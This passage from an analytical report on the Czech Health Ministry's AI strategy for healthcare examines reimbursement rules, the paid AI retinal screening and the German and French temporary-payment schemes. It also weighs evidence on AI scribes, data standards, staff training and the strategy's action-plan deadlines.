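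The decree also ties a provider's income to its past output. For 2026, the reference year is 2024 (Ministerstvo zdravotnictví, 2025). A negotiating text on acute inpatient care for 2027, published by the military health insurer VoZP (2026), uses 2025 as the reference year and sets a maximum payment, but exempts one procedure code from it. A hospital that examines more patients thanks to AI could reach its maximum and earn nothing extra. The ministry could avoid this by exempting a new AI procedure in the same way.

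Before the ministry writes the decree, insurers negotiate with providers, who are divided into 15 segments. The talks for 2026 ran from 30 January to 19 June 2025 and produced an agreement in only three segments, according to Česká lékařská komora. In radiology, the two sides drafted a joint proposal but did not approve it as an agreement. The talks for 2027 produced agreement in 11 segments and partial agreement in another, according to Domácí Politika's *Fakultní nemocnice dostanou o 2,45 procenta víc, regionální přes pět* (2026).

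When the talks fail, the ministry has to set the terms itself. The law requires a decree for every calendar year, so the ministry ruled out doing nothing in its explanatory report on the 2026 decree (Ministerstvo zdravotnictví, 2025). For 2027, it did this for acute inpatient care, follow-up inpatient care and outpatient specialists. The ministry can do more about payment than about most of the strategy's other areas because it can write its plans into a binding decree.

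The public health insurance system has little money to spare. It is expected to collect CZK 605 billion in 2027 and spend 604.9 billion, leaving a surplus of about CZK 100 million. Even that depends on an extra 13 billion from the state budget. Miroslav Jankůj, a deputy director of VZP, called the reimbursement decree tight but realistic in Český rozhlas Plus' *Úhradová vyhláška je napjatá, ale realistická* (2026). At a hypothetical fee of CZK 100 each, AI readings of the roughly one million screening mammograms done each year would use up the whole surplus.

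### From proposal to payment

According to Ministerstvo zdravotnictví's *Standardní postup předkládání návrhů na jednání pracovní skupiny k seznamu zdravotních výkonů* (2025), only the ministry, a health insurer or the relevant professional society can propose a new procedure for the list, so a company that makes an AI tool cannot apply itself. The maker of a program for chest X-rays, for example, would probably have to persuade the radiologists' society first.

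The proposal has to describe the procedure, the rules for billing it and the data for calculating its points. For a new procedure, the proposer must also assess how well it works, compare it with existing care where possible, and estimate the cost to the insurance system. The ministry checks the form, and the members of a working group have at least 30 days to comment. The group then votes in a closed meeting. It adopts a proposal if at least half of the members present vote for it and no more than one votes against.

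The group meets at least four times a year, usually in March, June, September and December. The March meeting is the last chance to get a procedure onto the list for the following January. The table follows the 2025 round and takes the filing date from Ministerstvo zdravotnictví's *Seznam předkladatelů* and the amended list from its *Vyhláška č. 424/2025 Sb* (2025).

| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| Last day to file for the March meeting | 13 December 2024 |
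| Working group votes | 5 March 2025 |
| Ministry issues the amended list | 17 October 2025 |
| Insurers start paying | 1 January 2026 |

Under the ministry's timetable, insurance starts paying for a new procedure about ten months after the working group approves it in March, or 19 months after approval in June. Counted from filing, the shortest wait is a little over a year, but a proposer who files one day too late for the March meeting waits about two years. Kajzar writes on Root.cz that a new procedure takes three to five years from approval to the reimbursement decree, which the timetable does not support if "approval" means the working group's vote.

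The figure is more plausible if it covers both certifying a finished product and getting it onto the list. According to the interview in POSITIV Business & Style, certification as a medical device takes 12 to 18 months. Listing adds one to two years, for a total of roughly two to three and a half years. A clinical study, a hesitant professional society or a proposal that needs a second attempt could easily bring the total to five. In the March 2025 round, for example, the ministry marked a paediatricians' proposal for assessing breastfeeding as moved from the December meeting and withdrawn.

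If most of the delay comes from certification and missing studies, a quicker vote in the working group will save little time. Insurers could save much more time by paying for a tool while its maker collects evidence, but they would risk paying for one that doesn't help.

From January 2027 the ministry is adding 112 procedures to the list of covered care, changing 256 and removing 19, at an estimated cost of CZK 627–644 million in the first year, according to Domácí Politika's *Vojtěch přidává do hrazené péče 112 výkonů za více než 600 milionů* (2026). That is about 0.1% of the system's spending. Examples include targeted treatment of prostate cancer, bronchoscopy with 3D navigation, and new procedures in screening for lung and bowel cancer. None of these examples is an AI tool, although the screening procedures may well involve images that a program could analyse.

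### The AI examination that insurers already pay for

Diabetes can damage the retina and eventually cause blindness. Every diabetic patient should have an eye examination once a year, but fewer than two thirds do, according to Kvapil. Kvapil describes paying for retinal photographs taken at the diabetologist's surgery as a new way to raise that share. A program assesses the photograph, so the patient doesn't have to make a separate trip to an eye doctor.

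*Informace pro poskytovatele v odbornosti 103*, an undated notice to diabetologists from the insurer Zaměstnanecká pojišťovna Škoda, lists the conditions under which insurers pay CZK 780 for each examination of both eyes. The surgery needs a certificate from the Czech Diabetes Society, a camera worth at least CZK 500,000 and software with a class II CE mark. It can bill for the examination once a year per patient, but not for patients who already have a diagnosis of retinopathy or a clouded lens.

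There are three billing codes, for a positive, a negative and an unreadable result. The price is the same whether the program finds damage or not, so the surgery has no financial reason to prefer either answer. To discourage careless photography, total payments for unreadable results can't exceed 10% of the payments for readable ones. A surgery with 900 readable examinations a year would earn CZK 702,000 for them and at most another CZK 70,200 for unreadable ones, enough to cover 90.

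The price still favours large practices. At CZK 780 per examination, a surgery must examine 642 patients to recover the cost of the cheapest permitted camera, not counting the software or a nurse's time.

All three codes carry the label "VZP", which suggests that the insurers introduced them outside the ministry's list. If so, insurers can already pay for an AI tool without waiting for the strategy when they see a reason to. They had a good reason in this case because the program makes possible an additional examination that many patients were missing, and insurers can count how many more patients now get it.

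A program that marks suspicious spots on a chest X-ray is harder to fit into this model. The insurer already pays for the X-ray and for the radiologist who reads it. A separate fee for the program would mean paying again for the same examination, so the insurer needs evidence that the program adds something to the radiologist's reading.

### Who pays in the meantime

Hospitals usually buy AI tools from their own budgets, because the ministry has no grants reserved for AI. Suppliers sometimes cover the cost temporarily. The General University Hospital's chest X-ray program, for instance, is on loan.

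Some facilities offer women an AI assessment of their mammogram if they pay an additional fee, according to the interview in POSITIV Business & Style. Women who can afford the fee get better screening if the program finds cancers that doctors would miss; otherwise they are paying only for reassurance. Either way, the practice fits badly with Vojtěch's aim of taking validated tools to patients wherever they can improve care.

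Under the 2027 decree, the largest hospitals will have less additional money than most to spend on AI tools that bring in no income. Payments to university hospitals will rise by 2.45%, compared with 5.36% for regional hospitals with an emergency department, Domácí Politika reports. Jankůj told Český rozhlas Plus that the university hospitals will not lose anything.

An example with invented figures shows the effect of the payment method. A program for chest X-rays costs CZK 600,000 a year, regardless of the number of images. It saves a radiologist 30 seconds per image, which is worth CZK 10 if an hour of the radiologist's work costs CZK 1,200. The hospital gets nothing extra for using the program under a fixed budget, but under per-procedure payment the insurer adds CZK 40 for each image the program reads.

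| Illustrative figures, CZK a year | Large hospital | Small hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 20,000 | 5,000 |
| Cost of the program | −600,000 | −600,000 |
| Value of time saved | +200,000 | +50,000 |
| **Result under a fixed budget** | **−400,000** | **−550,000** |
| Payments from insurers | +800,000 | +200,000 |
| **Result under per-procedure payment** | **+400,000** | **−350,000** |

Under the fixed budget, the program would have to save the large hospital 90 seconds per image to pay for itself. It would have to save the small hospital six minutes, which is probably more than a radiologist spends on an ordinary chest X-ray. With the additional CZK 40, the program breaks even at 12,000 images a year, so the small hospital still loses money. A licence priced per image would remove the small hospital's disadvantage, and the ministry could recommend such contracts.

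The saving of CZK 200,000 is also uncertain. The hospital gains this amount only if it pays for less overtime or uses the freed hours for other work. If it uses them to examine more patients, it may earn little extra income because of the limits in the decree.

Under per-procedure payment, the large hospital earns CZK 40 every time it runs the program, even on images where the program doesn't help, and the insurer pays CZK 800,000 for a program that costs CZK 600,000. If the program only saves the radiologist time, the insurer gains nothing. Under the fixed budget, if the program found lung cancers earlier and saved the insurer CZK 1 million in treatment, the hospital would still lose CZK 400,000 a year and might well cancel the contract.

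Insurers should not pay separately for every useful AI tool. A tool that mainly saves time should pay for itself through lower costs, and if it can't, it is probably too expensive. Separate payment makes sense when patients or the insurance system gain something that the hospital isn't paid for.

### The fast track

According to Kajzar on Root.cz, the strategy would speed up payment by allowing temporary reimbursement for digital applications that meet basic safety and regulatory conditions, such as the CE mark. Doctors would use an application in ordinary care while data are collected on its benefit to patients. Insurers would then pay for it permanently if the data confirm the benefit, and otherwise reimbursement would end.

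Only Kajzar reports the fast track, writing that the strategy "proposes" it. Domácí Politika mentions a common procedure for assessing payment and clearer rules on the supporting documents, but not temporary reimbursement. Brejlová doesn't mention it either. It is therefore safest to treat the fast track as an idea the ministry supports, with no rules yet on who may apply, how long the payment lasts or who collects the data.

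A similar idea has progressed further, to a draft law. On 29 October 2026, the ministry sent out for comment an amendment to the Public Health Insurance Act covering medical devices that providers bill separately. Insurers spend more than CZK 20 billion a year on these devices, according to Domácí Politika's *O úhradách za 20 miliard ročně má místo číselníku VZP rozhodovat SÚKL* (2026). VZP's catalogue currently determines what insurers pay for them. Under the amendment, SÚKL would set common values for comparable devices, publish them and revise them as needed.

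New devices would get permanent, temporary or "verification" payment, depending on how strong the evidence of their benefit is. Patients who start treatment under temporary payment would have some protection if that payment ends. A device only slightly better than existing ones could receive 20% more than the basic value.

Domácí Politika does not report whether the amendment covers software. A hospital can easily bill an implant separately, because one patient receives it. A program with a yearly licence serves thousands of patients and may not fit the definition. If the ministry wants the amendment to be the legal basis for the fast track, it should settle whether software is covered before the bill goes to Parliament.

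| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Payment for AI reading of retinal images | In use |
| Common procedure for assessing payment for AI | Announced in the strategy, rules not yet written |
| Temporary reimbursement for AI tools | Proposed in the strategy, according to Kajzar |
| Temporary payment for separately billed devices | Draft law, still needs approval by the government and Parliament |

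### The German and French models

Kajzar names Germany's DiGA and France's PECAN as the models for the fast track. Germany introduced the DiGA scheme (*digitale Gesundheitsanwendung*, or digital health application) with its Digital Healthcare Act of 2019, and the first apps entered it in 2020. A doctor or psychotherapist prescribes an app, for example for insomnia or anxiety, and the patient's insurer pays for it. France's PECAN (*prise en charge anticipée numérique*, or early digital coverage) started in 2023.

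| | DiGA (Germany) | PECAN (France) |
|---|---|---|
| Products | Apps that patients use, alone or together with a doctor | Digital therapies and remote monitoring of patients |
| Entry conditions | CE mark, data protection, security, first data and a study plan | CE mark, security, data exchange with other systems, a likely clinical or organisational benefit |
| Who decides | The federal medicines and devices institute (BfArM), within three months | Ministers, after an opinion from the national health authority (HAS) |
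| Temporary period | Up to 12 months, with a possible extension of up to 12 more | One year, not renewable |
| Price in that period | The maker sets it, within certain limits | The state sets a flat rate |
| Afterwards | Permanent listing at a negotiated price, or removal | Permanent payment through the ordinary lists, or none |

In Germany, a maker with good evidence can skip the temporary period and apply for permanent listing at once. From the thirteenth month, insurers pay a price that their national association negotiates with the maker, and an arbitration board sets the price if the two can't agree.

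German insurers have criticised the scheme mainly because they have to pay for apps before anyone has shown that the apps work, and because the maker largely chooses the price in the first year. In a hypothetical case where 10,000 patients used an app priced at €500 per patient and the app then failed its study, insurers would have spent €5 million on something of no proven value.

Makers reply that a small company can't pay for a large study without income, and that the later negotiation corrects a high first price. The point about income is fair, but studies can be supported without letting makers choose their own price. Negotiation also doesn't help if an app leaves the scheme before it happens. France's flat rate better limits the risk of overpaying, and it would suit Czech insurers, whose planned surplus is only CZK 100 million. However, a single rate can be too low for a complex tool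 and too high for a simple one.

Kajzar calls temporary reimbursement in both countries successful but gives no figures. Better evidence of success would be the share of admitted apps later shown to be beneficial and the amount insurers spent on the rest. The number of apps admitted would not be enough, because a scheme with low entry conditions can admit many that help nobody.

### Whether the model suits hospital tools

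Germany's DiGA scheme and France's PECAN scheme would not cover radiology and administration, the most common uses of AI that NCEZ found in Czech hospitals. DiGA requires that the patient use the app, which excludes a program used only by a radiologist, and PECAN is for therapies and remote monitoring. The Czech ministry can adopt the idea of temporary reimbursement, but it would need different rules to cover these uses.

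A German insurer pays for each patient's use of an app, so the maker earns more if more patients use it, but a hospital buys an AI program for a whole department and may already have it as part of a scanner. If Czech insurers started paying for every use, they could pay hospitals for software the hospitals had bought years ago. The ministry could limit the payment to new contracts, but that would be unfair to the hospitals that took the risk of buying early.

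According to Kajzar, a tool must be shown to benefit patients' health. A program that helps a radiologist finish the same work an hour earlier would not qualify, even if the hospital is short of radiologists and the extra hour shortens the wait for a scan. France accepts organisational benefits, and Germany counts some improvements in how patients receive care. The Czech ministry could accept such benefits too, but it should then require proof that patients wait less. Otherwise, insurers could pay for time savings that don't help patients.

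The list's rules also create a problem for tools that save time. The ministry calculates a procedure's points from data in the proposal, including the work involved. If AI made a reading much shorter, the ministry could reasonably lower the points, and the saving would pass from the hospital to the insurers. That may be right in the long run, but a hospital that expects it has less reason to buy the program or to report honestly how much time it saves.

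Evidence from routine care is cheaper than a trial and includes patients whom researchers often leave out, such as very old people with several diseases. But hospitals that use AI also differ in other ways from those that don't. If a hospital buys an AI program and a new scanner in the same year and then finds more tumours, its data can't show which of the two helped.

Sample size is also a problem. The Swedish breast-screening trial found 244 cancers with AI and 203 without it. The standard error of the difference is roughly √(244 + 203), or 21, so even with about 80,000 women, the difference of 41 is only 1.9 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold for ruling out chance. One hospital could never collect enough data in a year, but the national screening programme could if every site recorded its results in the same way.

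The ministry could make the comparison much fairer at little cost by drawing lots among the hospitals that apply, since insurers can't pay for a new tool everywhere at once. Half would receive temporary reimbursement in the first year and the rest a year later. Comparing the two groups during the first year would come close to a proper trial. A year is long enough to measure reading times, false alarms and the number of cancers found, but not to show whether patients live longer.

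Insurers would also need to know when a hospital has used AI, which hospital bills don't currently show. Robotic surgery may offer a precedent. In the March 2025 round, ÚZIS and the ministry proposed a new procedure code for it, according to Ministerstvo zdravotnictví. A similar code for AI could be worth zero points at first, so that it would cost insurers nothing but still show how many patients the tools reach, which the ministry's survey could not.

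A tool that fails is easier to remove in radiology than in digital therapy. Radiologists can go back to reading images without the program, while a patient using a therapy app loses treatment partway through when reimbursement ends. But the hospital may have signed a five-year contract and may no longer have enough radiologists to work without the tool. Hospitals that accept temporary reimbursement should therefore insist on a contract they can end when the reimbursement does.

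## Voice assistants, structured records and staff training

Kajzar hopes for the greatest relief from ambient scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the note, and whose main benefit is saving time. He writes on Root.cz that every hour with patients brings one to two hours of documentation and administration at the computer, and that the strategy mentions ambient scribes. In his book review, he says he already uses a Czech one, Auris One, which lets him face the patient while they talk.

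### From conversation to signed note

The doctor tells the patient about the recording and starts it on a phone or computer. Speech recognition turns the sound into text, and many products also identify who is speaking. A large language model then leaves out the small talk and arranges the rest as a note, with the complaint, history, findings and plan under separate headings. The doctor reads, corrects and signs the draft, and the note goes into the patient's record. Software that only transcribes is usually not a medical device, but the hospital still has to approve any cloud service that receives the recording.

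Each step can introduce errors. Speech recognition may transcribe "hypotension" as "hypertension". The language model may record a husband's heart attack as the patient's own. It may also add "lungs clear", because notes about a cough often contain that phrase, although the doctor never listened to the patient's chest. The doctor can catch this last error only by remembering the examination, so correcting each draft straight away is safer than leaving them all until the evening.

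### How much time doctors save

*Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity*, published by Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues in April 2026, covered 8,581 clinicians at five American university health systems, 1,809 of whom had received access to a scribe. For every eight hours of scheduled patient time, documentation fell from 2.68 to 2.57 hours among clinicians with a scribe and rose from 2.55 to 2.66 hours among the others, a difference of about 13 minutes between the two changes. After adjusting for the number of visits and other differences, the researchers estimated the saving at 16 minutes, or 10%. Work outside scheduled hours did not fall significantly, and clinicians with a scribe completed about one more visit every two weeks.

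The saving is small partly because writing notes is only part of the computer work. Before they had a scribe, the same clinicians spent 7.36 hours in the record system for every eight hours of patient time, which is close to the lower end of Kajzar's estimate. Documentation took just over a third of that time, and a scribe does not shorten the rest, such as reading results and ordering tests.

At four of the five sites, clinicians chose whether to use a scribe, so those who expected to benefit may have been more likely to sign up. Randomised trials avoid this problem. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) randomly assigned 238 doctors from 14 specialties to one of two products or to their usual way of working for two months. Compared with the control group, time spent on notes fell by 9.5% with Nabla and by 1.7% with Microsoft's DAX Copilot, though the latter difference could easily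 be chance. Doctors used the scribes in only about a third of visits, so regular users might save more. Rotenstein and colleagues found a saving of 27 minutes among clinicians who used a scribe for at least half of their visits, but these may be the people whom the software suits best.

A smaller trial at the American provider UW Health had better results. *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) describes the trial, which received no money from the software's maker. All 66 participants got the scribe, but they were randomly assigned to start in week 1, 7 or 13, so those still waiting served as the comparison. According to the website Rethinking Clinical Trials, time in notes fell by 21 minutes, work outside working hours by 30 minutes, and burnout by 20%.

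Doctors' own estimates of the time they save are less reliable. In the pilot study *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, computer logs showed that frequent users saved an average of 13.6 minutes a day on notes, or a little over an hour in a five-day week, while most participants reported saving hours a week. A scribe may still make work less tiring even if it saves little time. Doctors in the two-product trial reported a lower task load with DAX Copilot, although it did not save them a significant amount of time. But they knew which group they were in, which may have influenced their answers.

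Simulations can also exaggerate the benefit. In *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, documentation took up 36.3% of a simulated primary care visit without a scribe and 11.2% with one, but the visits were not significantly shorter. The review *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* pooled the research and found a small average saving in documentation time, but the margin of error included zero. A Czech surgery should therefore expect to save minutes a day and check its own computer logs before paying for a long contract.

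### How good the drafts are

Doctors in the two-product trial reported that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally" (2.7 and 2.8 on a five-point scale). The trial recorded one mild adverse event in two months, which is reassuring about harm over that period. But doctors could report only the errors they noticed, so the trial doesn't show how many they missed.

According to NEJM Clinician, researchers from the US Veterans Health Administration recorded five simulated primary care visits, had 11 AI scribes and several human clinicians write notes from the recordings, and asked raters to score the notes without knowing who or what had written them. Two visits included accented speech, one had background noise, and in one both people wore masks. *AI ambient dictation falls short of human notes in primary care* (epocrates, 2026) reports that the AI scribes' notes scored up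 to 23 points lower than the human ones on a 50-point scale. The AI notes were especially weak in thoroughness, organisation and usefulness, according to UW Medicine (2026).

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the scribes, because the raters judged drafts that no doctor had corrected, and clinicians who know they are in a study may write better notes than they do at the end of a long day. But the scribes' weakness in thoroughness still matters, because an omission is harder to notice than a wrong word. A doctor may notice a penicillin allergy recorded for the wrong patient, but a draft that leaves out an allergy gives no sign that anything is missing.

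These studies tested notes from American clinics. Before recommending a product, the ministry could repeat the veterans' test in Czech, with regional accents, Czech medicine brand names and patients who speak Czech as a second language. A few dozen simulated consultations would cost little and put no patient's data at risk.

### One note stored in two ways

Kajzar's main objection on Root.cz concerns what happens to a good note afterwards. If the scribe puts one long paragraph into the surgery's software, it saves that doctor time and effort, as he says it already does. It doesn't help the health system as a whole, because another program needs to know which words are the patient's history, which are medicines and which are the working diagnosis. Otherwise the doctor has to move pieces of text into the right boxes by hand. Kajzar also works as a consultant on how computer systems represent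 meaning, so he has a professional interest in the subject, but an invented example supports his point:

*Woman, 58, treated for high blood pressure. Dry cough for three weeks, probably from ramipril. Mother had diabetes. Rash after penicillin as a child. Blood pressure 150/95. Stop ramipril, start losartan 50 mg once a day.*

A colleague can read this in ten seconds. Software could store the same information in separate fields, using international codes for diseases (ICD-10), medicines (ATC) and measurements (LOINC):

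| Field | Entry | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | High blood pressure | ICD-10 I10 |
| Medicine stopped | Ramipril | ATC C09AA05 |
| Medicine started | Losartan 50 mg, once a day | ATC C09CA01 |
| Personal history | Penicillin allergy | ICD-10 Z88.0 |
| Family history | Diabetes | ICD-10 Z83.3 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 150 mmHg | LOINC 8480-6 |

A text search for "diabetes" would include this woman among diabetic patients, although only her mother had the disease, while a search by diagnosis code would leave her out. If another doctor prescribed amoxicillin, a type of penicillin, the prescribing software could warn about her allergy. It could also check new medicines against losartan rather than ramipril, which she no longer takes. With blood pressure stored as a number, the surgery could list every patient whose pressure stayed high for a year.

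Language models weaken Kajzar's argument somewhat, because they can read free text and usually tell the mother's illness from the daughter's. The Health Ministry's November 2025 guideline lists extracting diagnoses and medicines from text and assigning ICD-10 codes among the uses of AI. But if every hospital, insurer and registry extracts the data for itself, each may make different mistakes, and none of them was at the appointment. It is safer for the scribe to propose the codes once and for the doctor who saw the patient to confirm them.

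If a doctor sees 30 patients a day and needs 20 seconds to check the codes for each, the checks take ten minutes a day, more than half of the average saving that Rotenstein and colleagues found. The benefit goes mostly to other doctors and to the system, which is a good reason for the ministry not to leave the decision to each surgery. A wrong code also spreads further than a wrong sentence, since programs act on it automatically. Surgeries should keep the free text too, because the table has no place to record a doctor's uncertainty.

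### Old software and closed interfaces

However accurate a scribe's codes are, the surgery's software must be able to store them. Kajzar describes surgery software that is 20 or 30 years old and a market dominated by a few suppliers. A surgery with decades of records in one company's format finds it hard to change supplier, a problem known as vendor lock-in. The suppliers have little interest in open interfaces, which let other companies' programs read and write data.

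In his book review, Kajzar adds that most Czech surgeries and hospitals use closed, outdated systems, and that suppliers sell interfaces as expensive custom development. Doctors then have to copy information by hand into an AI tool that runs in a separate browser window. He gives no figures for prices or market shares, so it is hard to judge how widespread the problem is. The incentive he describes is plausible, though, because opening a system makes it easier for customers to buy a competitor's scribe or switch suppliers.

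When hospitals buy new software, they can require a documented interface in the tender, a fixed price for using it, and a full export of the data when the contract ends. A single general practitioner has much less bargaining power. The European Health Data Space should help, because makers of record systems will have to build in a standard component for exchanging data, in stages from March 2029. NZIP describes the regulation as a single legal and technical framework for such systems across the EU. In the meantime, the ministry could publish a list of systems with open interfaces, so that doctors can at least compare them before signing.

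### Data standards and the national information system

The strategy covers data infrastructure, but Brejlová mentions no particular standard or deadline for suppliers. Much of the groundwork comes from the ministry's older e-health programme.

*Klinická terminologie SNOMED CT* (Kružík, 2025) lists the projects, which include Czech translations of LOINC and SNOMED CT (a large international dictionary of clinical terms) and a national terminology server where software can look up the codes. The programme is also preparing standards for the most important types of record, and converters between the Czech data format DASTA and FHIR, the international standard for exchanging health data. A converter lets a hospital keep its old system and still send data in the new format. But it can't separate information that the old system stored together, so the note about the woman's cough would still arrive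 as one block of text.

In *Strategie Interoperability*, Kružík (2025) names finding a "reasonable" degree of standardisation as one of the main challenges. The ministry needs to standardise records enough for computers to use them, without making doctors spend their appointments filling in boxes. Scribe software could make more standardisation reasonable, because it would fill in the boxes and doctors would only check them.

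The ministry is also building a shared health record. NCEZ planned for providers to start sharing the results of preventive and screening examinations electronically in January 2026, with a pilot phase first. A provider's software sends an entry as soon as the doctor saves it, and the central system checks its format, its meaning and whether it makes sense. In late 2026, Plzeňské novinky's *Stát chce sdílet zdravotní data. Kdo ochrání soukromí pacientů?* reported that the government was introducing electronic referrals and still preparing electronic health records. Vojtěch expects the planned amendment to the e-health law to save the insurance system billions of crowns a year, according to Novinky. Fewer repeated examinations could provide part of that saving, but only if doctors can find and trust earlier results.

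On Root.cz, Kajzar calls the National Health Information System (NZIS) a huge advantage for the country. The system, run by ÚZIS, combines disease registries and registers of providers and health workers with data on the care that insurers pay for. Because insurance is compulsory, the payment data cover almost the whole population, which few countries can offer researchers. But a payment record shows only that a patient had a chest X-ray, not what the radiologist saw on it. NZIS is therefore useful for finding out what happened to patients later, such as whether a nodule turned out to be cancer, but it is a poor source of the clinical details that a model needs as input. In 2022, ÚZIS promised to centralise data without burdening health staff. Coded records from surgeries could supply the missing details without adding to staff's work, provided the software sends them automatically.

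### What the law and the guideline ask of staff

Article 4 of the AI Act has applied since 2 February 2025. Its original wording requires organisations that supply or use AI systems to do their best to ensure that their staff have sufficient "AI literacy". How much is sufficient depends on what the staff already know, where they use the AI and on whom. The article doesn't require a set number of hours or an exam. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed removing this duty and having itself and the member states encourage such training instead. A year later, Kajzar still described it as a duty to staff, but without quoting the article. A hospital should therefore check the text as amended in July 2026 before copying the older wording into its internal rules.

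The Health Ministry is more specific in its advisory November 2025 guideline. It asks for training at least once a year and after every update that changes how staff use a system. Managers should record attendance and arrange extra teaching for employees who need it. For diagnostic AI, the maker or supplier should train users before they start. Suppliers know their product best, but they have a reason to emphasize its functions over its failures. A hospital should therefore add a session led by its own doctors, using errors the system made with the hospital's patients.

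Training also has to cover the tools that staff use without permission. Kajzar's review cites Michal Opatřil's point, in the first Czech book on AI in healthcare, that managers ban public AI models but health workers use them anyway on their own phones, with no contract and no control over the data. Staff need an approved tool that does the same job and someone to ask about it, because a course that only repeats the ban won't change this.

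According to Kajzar, the strategy acknowledges that Czechia has had no national competence framework, a common description of what health workers should know about AI. Without one, a nurse who completes a course in Brno has no standard way to show a hospital in Ostrava what she learned. In the training for doctors that the Health Ministry outlines in its survey slides, medical students would learn general principles and critical evaluation, doctors in specialist training would learn to use AI in their own field, and later courses would cover new developments. The outline leaves out nurses and other staff, although a nurse may well be the first to see a warning from an AI program.

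### What respondents asked for

The ministry also asked its survey respondents what kind of training they would prefer.

| Type of training | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Practical workshops with specific tools | 27.8% |
| Short online modules on basic principles | 17.7% |
| Legal and ethical aspects | 15.5% |
| Training for "AI ambassadors" in the workplace | 14.8% |
| Data, interoperability and cybersecurity | 14.1% |
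| Longer courses with a certificate | 7.2% |
| No interest in training | 2.9% |

The 27.8% figure for workshops probably understates the demand. No whole number out of 105 respondents gives that percentage, so people could evidently choose several options, and the ministry calculated shares of all the answers. The smallest total that produces all seven percentages is 277 answers, 77 of them for workshops. In that case, at least 73% of the respondents wanted workshops, and only about 8% wanted no training.

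### Three skills

Kajzar writes that doctors don't need to understand how a neural network works, but must be able to evaluate its output critically. He names three skills that doctors could practise in a workshop.

Staff should know the limits of the data a model was trained on. For a scribe, they should ask the supplier how much Czech medical speech the training data contained, and whether the speakers included children, older people and people with regional accents. If the supplier can't answer, staff should check notes about these patients especially carefully.

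They must also recognise when a model has invented something or given a distorted recommendation. A lecture on these "hallucinations" is unlikely to be enough, because invented findings look like real ones. It would be better to play participants a recorded consultation, give them a draft record of it with five planted errors, including an omission, and count how many each person finds. Repeating the exercise a year later would show whether they had become less careful.

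Finally, doctors should be able to explain an AI output to a patient. A patient with a headache might arrive with a chatbot's answer that lists a brain tumour. The doctor could explain that the chatbot listed possible causes without examining her, then tell her which signs of a tumour he looked for, what he found, and which new symptoms she should come back for. Just telling her that chatbots are unreliable would not calm her much.

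## Who has to do what, and by when

The ministry has six months from the strategy's approval to produce the first action plans, according to Domácí Politika. If it approved the strategy on the day of the presentation, 24 November 2026, the plans are due by 24 May 2027. The exact approval date is uncertain, but Kajzar said on Root.cz on 2 December that the strategy had been approved, so the deadline is 2 June 2027 at the latest.

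| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| First action plans | By 24 May 2027, if approval and presentation fell on the same day |
| Evaluation of the tasks | Every year |
| Interim review of the strategy | 2028 at the latest |
| Final review | 2030 |

In late May 2027, the strategy will have about two years and seven months left to run. If the ministry holds the interim review in January 2028, the first plans will be only seven months old, and officials will be able to count published documents but measure hardly any effects on patients. A review at the end of 2028 would cover about 19 months of work and be more useful, even though it would leave only a year to correct mistakes. The final review comes after the general election due in autumn 2029, so another minister may have to answer for the results.

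Payment has the tightest deadlines. Insurers and providers ended their talks about 2026 payments on 19 June 2025. If the talks about 2028 follow the same pattern, a plan published on 24 May 2027 will leave the negotiators less than four weeks to take account of it. Adding a procedure to the payment list takes longer. Under the ministry's usual timetable, a new AI procedure that the working group approves at any meeting from June 2027 to March 2028 would first be paid for in January 2029, the strategy's last year. A procedure approved at the March 2027 meeting could be paid for a year earlier, but the proposer would have to file it before the action plans exist.

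The first plans are to focus on guidance, payment rules, education and data infrastructure. The guidance should come first because the other work depends on it. It has to define the right evidence before insurers can ask for it, and set out a validation procedure before lecturers can teach it.

### A test for every measure

Foldyna Hellová told Domácí Politika that each measure needs a responsible person, a date and a way of evaluating its benefit. These are good criteria, and "support AI education for health workers" would meet none of them. The table shows invented measures that would meet all three, at least as written.

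| Measure | Responsible | Date | Sign of benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template for data protection impact assessments | The ministry's health technologies section | September 2027 | The longest contract negotiations fall from nine months to six |
| Workshops on errors in AI drafts | Institute for Postgraduate Medical Education | December 2027 | A year later, participants still find four out of five planted errors |
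| Common test of chest X-ray programs | Competence centre with the radiologists' society | June 2028 | 30 hospitals use the result |

The last measure, use of the result by 30 hospitals, would show that the test is popular, but patients benefit only if those hospitals reject poor programs or use good ones better. A stronger measure would be the number of false alarms per 1,000 X-rays before and after hospitals use the result.

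The ministry also needs starting values to compare later results with. It already has one from its February survey, in which 39% of facilities had no internal rules for AI. A fall to 20% would be progress if the same facilities answered the same question again. But a hospital can quickly adopt rules by copying the ministry's guideline, so the ministry should also check whether staff follow them.

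### Officials, advisers and a centre that doesn't exist yet

Foldyna Hellová's health technologies section will presumably coordinate the plans, with Gřunděl's department doing much of the daily work. The ministry also has a Committee for Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare. In its spring answer, the ministry presented the committee as part of its response to unresolved legal questions, but did not explain who sits on it or whether it can make decisions.

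Two of the minister's advisers have AI among their tasks, according to the Health Ministry's list, *Seznam poradců ministra zdravotnictví* (June 2026). Aleš Tichopád advises on putting the AI strategy into practice, especially on data and decision support, and on health technology assessment, which weighs a treatment's benefits against its costs. Ondřej Volný, a neurologist, advises on how Czech healthcare should adopt certified AI tools. Both could help write the plans, but they would be poor choices for the "responsible" column because advisers have no authority over officials.

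The competence centre promised in the e-health strategy was still only planned in the spring. It would be the obvious place to review manufacturers' studies for small hospitals, but it would need doctors and statisticians as well as lawyers. If the first action plans give the centre tasks without an opening date and staff, Gřunděl's department will have to do the work.

The ministry depends heavily on other institutions for education. The outline of doctors' training in Ministerstvo zdravotnictví's *Národní průzkum MZd Umělá inteligence se stává běžnou součástí českého zdravotnictví* (2026) lists the medical faculties, the postgraduate institute, the specialist societies and the education ministry. A deadline for training medical students is therefore credible only if the faculties have agreed to it.

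### The memorandum of July 2026

The ministry signed a general cooperation agreement with the Czech Medical Association on 18 February, according to ČLS JEP (2026). The memorandum of 8 July deals specifically with AI and adds two partners, the Czech Association for Artificial Intelligence and the Institute for Postgraduate Medical Education. It is meant to help bring certified tools into clinical practice, the University of Ostrava reports.

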